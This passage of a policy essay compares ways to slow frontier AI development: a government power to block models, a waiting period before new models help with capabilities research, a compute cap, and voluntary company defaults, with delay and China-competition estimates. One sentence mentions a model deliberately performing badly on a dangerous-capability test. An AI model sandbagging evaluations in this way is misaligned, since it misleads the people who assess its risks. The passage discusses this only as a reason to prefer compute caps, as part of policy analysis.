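This response was more forceful than any the companies' own rules had produced. As far as the public record shows, no developer has withdrawn a model already on sale because it crossed a threshold in the developer's framework. The United States does have an enforcer with the power to act within weeks, so the claim that AI has no enforcer needs amending. But no published rule specifies when that enforcer should act.

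Without a stated rule, a developer can't build safeguards in advance to meet the government's standard. If the standard is "similar to Fable 5", the developer needs to know which capabilities officials compared and how they tested them. Outsiders can't tell whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike, or whether it would restrict a third company with a similar model. Officials also have no obligation to step in next time.

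### A blocking power, a waiting period and a cap

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The main American proposals differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Proposal | What somebody has to judge | What happens if nobody decides |
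|---|---|---|
| Power to block a model | Whether it poses an unacceptable risk | The release goes ahead |
| Waiting period before a model helps with research | Whether it is significantly more capable than earlier ones | The wait runs its course |
| Cap on computing power for capabilities research | Which work improves capabilities | The cap stays in force |

Anthropic's plan, published in June 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review. The government could "block or deter" a dangerous deployment. Fines would depend on a company's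 worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Amodei, in an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration. The plan is weaker than that comparison suggests, because a new airliner can't carry passengers until the agency approves it. Under Anthropic's plan, as Amodei describes it, the government can block a model if it determines, in light of an outside assessment, that the risk is unacceptable. If the agency responsible were slow or understaffed, models would therefore be released without a decision. Congress could reverse that default by requiring approval before release. In November Amodei extended the idea to training and internal use, which the June summary had not covered.

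Amodei's proposed waiting period is a true default. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive and investor pressure. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

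Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would be without the newest model about 15% of the time. A 60-day wait would raise that to about two-thirds, and with a 90-day wait they would almost always be working one model behind. The rule should compare each model with the newest one that has completed the wait, so that a company can't avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements.

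Lifland models the median delay from each version, with wide ranges around the medians. If the 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the white-collar milestone by about four weeks. In both cases, the white-collar milestone is delayed about twice as long as the AI research milestone, probably because each model arrives later and so can be used to develop the next one only later.

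The third proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), comes from Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project. It would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. Their example company uses 64% for this research, so the cap would cut the research's computing power by more than three-quarters. The company could use the other 85% to serve customers or study safety. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

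A cap of this kind doesn't require measuring dangerous capabilities, so a model that deliberately did badly on a test would not affect it. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, convert usage on different chips into a common unit and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. But somebody has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This closes an easy loophole but also discourages some useful safety research.

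*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from AI Futures Project, has a way to reduce the sorting. Companies would spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they had to publish. A company could still pass off capabilities research as safety research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

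The think tank IFP suggests keeping a threshold but using it to trigger the same kind of response as the cap. If automated AI research exceeded a level that posed severe risks, the government would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff elsewhere. Companies would avoid the cost until the danger was closer, but it would again be hard to decide when they had reached the threshold.

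### False alarms, rivals abroad and arbitrary power

A default will sometimes hold back a safe model, and how much that matters depends on what the default stops. During a waiting period, a company can still sell its new model, so a false alarm only slows its research somewhat. The AI Futures Project points out that such a rule has its largest effect if AI is speeding up research quickly. If sceptics are right that AI adds little, researchers lose little by using an older model for two months, so the waiting period does the least harm when it turns out to have been unnecessary. A 15% cap doesn't have this advantage, because it cuts research by the same amount whether or not the danger is real.

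A block on release is more burdensome, so there should be a way to lift it. The snapback let the country that started the process cancel it within 30 days. An AI law could similarly lift a block as soon as an independent evaluator found the safeguards adequate, and set a deadline for the evaluator to decide. If the evaluator missed the deadline, the block should stay for the most dangerous capabilities and lapse for the rest.

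The usual objection to American limits is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about 4 to 8 months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they learn from American models and methods. On those figures, a wait that delays AI by 2 to 5 months would use up less than half of that year, while a cap that delays it by a year could use up all of it. China might also follow the American example, and time spent improving security would make American models harder to steal. The estimates come from one group, which has argued for slowing down, so they deserve some caution.

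Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supports other ways to hold China back, such as limits on chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead could last, and so would require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, domestic defaults are not enough on their own, but they are still worth having because companies would need much of the same logging and auditing to carry out an international deal. Competition between American companies is easier to deal with, because a federal law would bind all of them.

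A harder objection to answer is that officials who can block a model might use that power arbitrarily, to punish a company that had criticised the government or favour one that had supported it. Anthropic's plan would limit the power to four dangers and add protections against favouritism. The AI Futures Project prefers compute limits partly because the same percentage applies to every company and an auditor can catch an exception, whereas judgements about a model's safety are easier to manipulate. Lifland still supports a power to block models, arguing that it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks in the public's interest.

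The restrictions of mid-2026 support both sides. They show that officials can use a broad power with little explanation, but also that American officials already have such a power, so a law requiring published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would restrain them as well as strengthen them. A default that delayed every qualifying model by the same number of days would restrain them further, because they wouldn't have to choose a target.

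### Defaults a company could adopt now

A developer doesn't need a law to adopt any of the following:

- Longer waits: the period before a new model may help with capabilities research grows by a week with each model, up to 60 days, unless the board votes to stop the increase and publishes its reasons.
- Permission that lapses: staff lose access to a new internal model after 60 days unless an outside evaluator has reported on it and the board has read the report.
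- Notice of weaker rules: any change that loosens the safety framework takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it.
- Compute reports: the company publishes audited figures on how it uses its chips, and promises a cap that starts automatically once named rivals publish the same promise.

The first two need almost no cooperation once in place, because the company's own systems can refuse access until a date passes or someone files a report. This avoids the Security Council's difficulty with Iran, where the default changed the rules but other people had to apply them. The compute reports require the most work, and a cap that depends on what rivals do might never take effect.

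The notice period would be the most useful of the four, because it protects the others. Under a 90-day notice rule, for example, Anthropic's last-minute narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 would have come too late to apply to its ASL-3 safeguards. An emergency exception would be reasonable for a rule that turned out to be dangerous, if someone outside management had to approve the exception.

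A company could also give these promises some legal force by writing them into the framework it publishes under SB 53. Breaking the notice rule would then probably count as failing to comply with the framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. To make a breach more expensive, the company could deposit a much larger sum with an independent trustee, who would give it away if an agreed evaluator found that the company had broken the rule.
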